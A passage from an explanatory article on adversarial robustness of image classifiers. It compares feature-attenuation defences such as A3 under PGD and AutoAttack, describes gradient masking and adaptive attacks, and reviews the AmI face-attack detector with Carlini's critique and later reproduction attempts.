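| Channel | Masked | Original | Attenuated | Amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 4 | 4 × 0.133 = 0.53 | 4 × 1.867 = 7.47 |
| 2 | yes | 3 | 3 × 0.133 = 0.40 | 3 × 1.867 = 5.60 |
| 3 | no | 2 | 2 × 0.867 = 1.73 | 2 × 1.133 = 2.27 |
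| 4 | no | 1 | 1 × 0.867 = 0.87 | 1 × 1.133 = 1.13 |

The two strongest channels become the two weakest. But the masked channels don't always lose the most. If the mask covered only channel 4, f would be ln 2 / ln 11, or 0.289. Attenuation would then multiply channel 4 by 0.711 and the other three by 0.289. In a real layer, the total magnitude is much larger, and the logarithm makes it less likely that unmasked channels lose more than masked ones. With a total of 10,000 and half of it under the mask, f is 0.925, so attenuation nearly removes the masked channels.

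Two extra losses teach the module what to mask. The ranking loss compares the classifier's ordinary loss in the two modes:

$$L_{\text{rank}} = \max\big(L_{\text{attenuated, attacked picture}} - L_{\text{amplified, clean picture}},\; 0\big)$$

One loss is zero once the attenuated features of the attacked image produce a better prediction than the amplified features of the clean image. The other loss pulls the attenuated logits for attacked and clean images together and pushes them away from the amplified logits.

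### Why the gain shrinks under AutoAttack

Gonçalves and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each module and tested it at an L∞ limit of 8/255. The last column is how far, in percentage points, 20-step PGD overstates robust accuracy compared with AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 85.04% | 49.12% | 44.28% | 4.84 |
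| With CAS | 82.45% | 50.02% | 43.40% | 6.62 |
| With CIFS | 80.62% | 51.30% | 43.65% | 7.65 |
| With FSR | 82.78% | 51.45% | 45.92% | 5.53 |
| With A3 | 84.37% | 58.66% | 47.28% | 11.38 |

Under PGD-20, all four modules seem to help, and A3 gains 9.5 points. Under AutoAttack, A3 gains 3.0 points, and the networks with CAS and CIFS are less robust than the one without a module, which testing only with PGD would not have shown.

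A gap like this can be a sign of gradient masking, in which PGD fails even though a harmful change exists nearby. Rounding and random noise can cause gradient masking. A defence called k-WTA, which kept only the strongest activations, looked robust until researchers found that it obscured its gradients.

Gonçalves and colleagues designed A3 to be differentiable for this reason, and it passed three standard checks. Accuracy fell when PGD took more steps and when the limit was larger, and attacks with access to gradients did better than one without. A network that fails any of these checks probably has a serious masking problem. But passing them doesn't prove that the attack was strong, since PGD-20 still missed many errors that AutoAttack found.

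Their other tests help to show where A3's gains come from. All of these figures are for the same ResNet-18.

| Version | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 49.12% | 44.28% |
| Trained with A3, module off in the test | 51.56% | 46.72% |
| Trained with A3, masked channels set to zero | 51.02% | 46.55% |
| Trained with A3, amplification on in the test | 50.38% | 45.92% |
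| A3 as intended | 58.66% | 47.28% |

Training with A3 raises accuracy by 2.4 points under both PGD-20 and AutoAttack, even with the module off. Switching on attenuation adds another 7.1 points under PGD-20, but only 0.6 under AutoAttack and 0.7 under Carlini and Wagner's attack, which uses differences between logits instead of the training loss. Most of the module's benefit at test time therefore seems to come from disrupting PGD's search. The 2.4-point gain is more reliable because it comes from the network's weights.

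Even amplification, which serves as the bad example, leaves the network more robust than one trained without A3. Clean accuracy with amplification is 84.16%, almost the same as with attenuation. The two modes differ more in confidence, which averages 93% on correct answers with amplification and 65% with attenuation.

The value of learning from both modes also depends on the attack. When Gonçalves and colleagues replaced the ranking loss with an ordinary loss on the attenuated features, accuracy fell by 5.2 points under PGD-20 but by only 0.55 points under AutoAttack. The smaller drop might disappear in a second training run.

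A3 still has a modest, fairly consistent advantage. Across two networks and three forms of adversarial training, it raised AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.4 to 3.4 points and added less than half a percent to the computation. On Tiny ImageNet with a wide ResNet, however, a module called EMFF did better in two of the three forms of training.

### Attacks that take the module into account

AutoAttack has no attacks designed specifically for A3. An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the defence to look for its weak points. For A3, a tester could start by making adversarial images with the module off and checking whether they still work with it on, which avoids any misleading gradients the module produces.

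A stronger attack would also try to fool the mask. Let K be the set of channels that the module leaves unmasked in the original picture. The attacker can maximize

$$\max_{i \neq y} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_y + \lambda \sum_{c \in K} m_c(x')$$

The first part promotes a wrong answer or suppresses the right one, and the sum pushes useful channels into the mask, where the module usually turns them down sharply. The tester should try several values of λ, including zero, and count a picture as robust only if the model still classifies it correctly under every version of the attack. When Gonçalves and colleagues kept only the masked channels, clean accuracy was 32.4%, so an attack that reversed the mask, which they did not test, could do a lot of damage.

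The mask formula also includes random noise. If the noise stays on in the finished network, the attack needs to average over it. The same applies to the module in *Feature Statistics with Uncertainty Help Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which randomly resamples the mean and spread of each channel. Wang, Zhou and colleagues report 50% to 80% accuracy under Carlini and Wagner's attack for networks whose accuracy otherwise collapses. Because the gain is so large, a test with averaged gradients is essential.

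### Strengthening the neurons for eyes and noses

A defence from 2018 shows how much can depend on the choice of attack. Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, tried to detect adversarial faces by checking whether a network had relied on attributes that people recognize. Their method, AmI, looks for the neurons, or units, that respond to the eyes, nose and mouth:

1. It replaces the nose in a photograph with other people's noses and records which neurons change more than the median for their layer.
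2. It copies the original nose onto other faces and records which neurons change no more than the median.
3. It keeps the neurons that pass both tests, which the paper calls attribute witnesses, and repeats the process for the other attributes.
4. It makes a second copy of the network that strengthens the witnesses and weakens other neurons.
5. It flags a picture as adversarial if the two networks give different names.

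On its own, the first test would also keep neurons that react to almost any change, and the second would keep neurons that hardly react to anything. Using either test alone doubled or tripled the false alarms.

For a witness with activity v, the strengthened value is

$$v' = 1.15\,v + \left(1 - e^{-(v-\min)/(\beta\sigma)}\right)v$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the witnesses in the layer, min is presumably their lowest value, and β is 60. A witness one standard deviation above the minimum grows by about 17%. Other neurons shrink if they are more active than the average witness.

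AmI detected 94% of adversarial pictures on average across seven kinds of attack on the VGG-Face network. It also flagged 9.91% of ordinary pictures, so a face-recognition gate using it would stop about one genuine user in ten. Tao and colleagues tested the two halves of the method separately.

| Version | False alarms | Patch attack detected | FGSM detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthening only | 2.33% | 8% | 46% |
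| Weakening only | 7.87% | 94% | 86% |
| Both | 9.91% | 97% | 91% |

Most of the method's effect came from weakening the other neurons. Removing the witnesses for one attribute, such as the nose, hardly changed the detection rate but raised false alarms to between 18% and 27%. Tao and colleagues take the steady detection rate as a sign of robustness. It could also mean that detection depends little on which neurons the method strengthens. Choosing the same number of neurons at random would be a useful control.

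The method's main weakness was the way its developers tested it. Carlini (2019) concluded in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* that the defence was not robust. His attack ignored the defence while altering each photograph. It chose a wrong name at random and changed the photograph until the original network gave that name with high confidence. If the second network gave a different name, the attack tried again with another wrong name.

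This worked for every photograph, with a median of 25 attempts. The changes stayed within an L∞ limit of 0.01, about a third of the usual limit. A median of 25 corresponds to roughly a 2.7% chance of success per attempt. AmI could therefore catch about 97% of attempts and still give no protection against someone who can check pictures against the detector before using one. Carlini expected an attack designed specifically against AmI to need far less work.

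Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, later tried to reproduce both sets of results. With β at its published value of 60, AmI detected 19% of one set of patch attacks instead of the reported 97%, and 66% of FGSM pictures instead of 91%. To match the published rates, they had to use a different β for almost every attack, ranging from 8 to 19. Results also varied with the operating system and the software framework.

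Ma and colleagues then made 6,705 adversarial pictures with Carlini's code. AmI detected none of them with β at 60 but all of them with β at 5. They conclude that AmI still works against this attack, and criticize Carlini for counting only pictures that fooled both networks. But an attacker needs to fool both networks. The pictures had also passed a check at β = 60, so testing them at β = 5 uses an attack aimed at a different version of the detector. An attacker could repeat the search with β at 5.

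Lowering β also makes the second network more different from the first. The witness that grew by 17% now grows by 33%, and the effect builds up over the layers. The two networks may then classify many ordinary faces differently, and Ma and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for the new setting. A fair test would fix β using ordinary pictures, report the false alarms, and only then run an attack by someone who knows β.

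Researchers are still working on this kind of detector, for example in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025). SAEgis, which uses a sparse autoencoder instead of hand-marked attributes, needs the same kind of test.

### Testing the modules on attribute edits

The main tests of CAS, CIFS, FSR and A3 use norm-bounded attacks. A3 learns its mask from PGD images perturbed by at most 8/255, so it learns which channels to turn down when faint noise is present. A strong colour shift may disturb different channels, including ones that the mask normally protects. The modules might still help against such shifts, but AutoAttack scores are not evidence that they do, because networks that scored highest on AutoAttack did far worse than GAT when attributes changed.

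AmI has a more basic problem with attribute edits. It depends on the eyes, nose and mouth in an adversarial picture still looking like the real person's, so that a network relying on them gives the right name. If an attacker changes the nose itself, both versions of the network may rely on the new nose and give the same wrong name. In the 2018 tests, AmI detected only 85% of attacks that used eyeglass-shaped patches, its lowest rate for any attack.

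To find out whether a module helps, a tester can train the same network with and without it, then compare the two over a fixed range for each attribute. The tester should also run the trained network with the module off, because A3's results show that training and test-time scaling can have very different effects. For a single attribute, gradient masking can't hide a failure if the tester tries many settings. For combinations of attributes, the tester should repeat the search with a method that uses only the network's outputs.

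If the module fails this test, a developer could replace some of the PGD pictures in its training data with attribute edits. The mask might then learn which channels become unreliable when the colour or light changes. It might also learn to turn down colour for every picture, which would reduce accuracy on classes that depend on colour, such as lemons, so the developer should check clean accuracy for each class.
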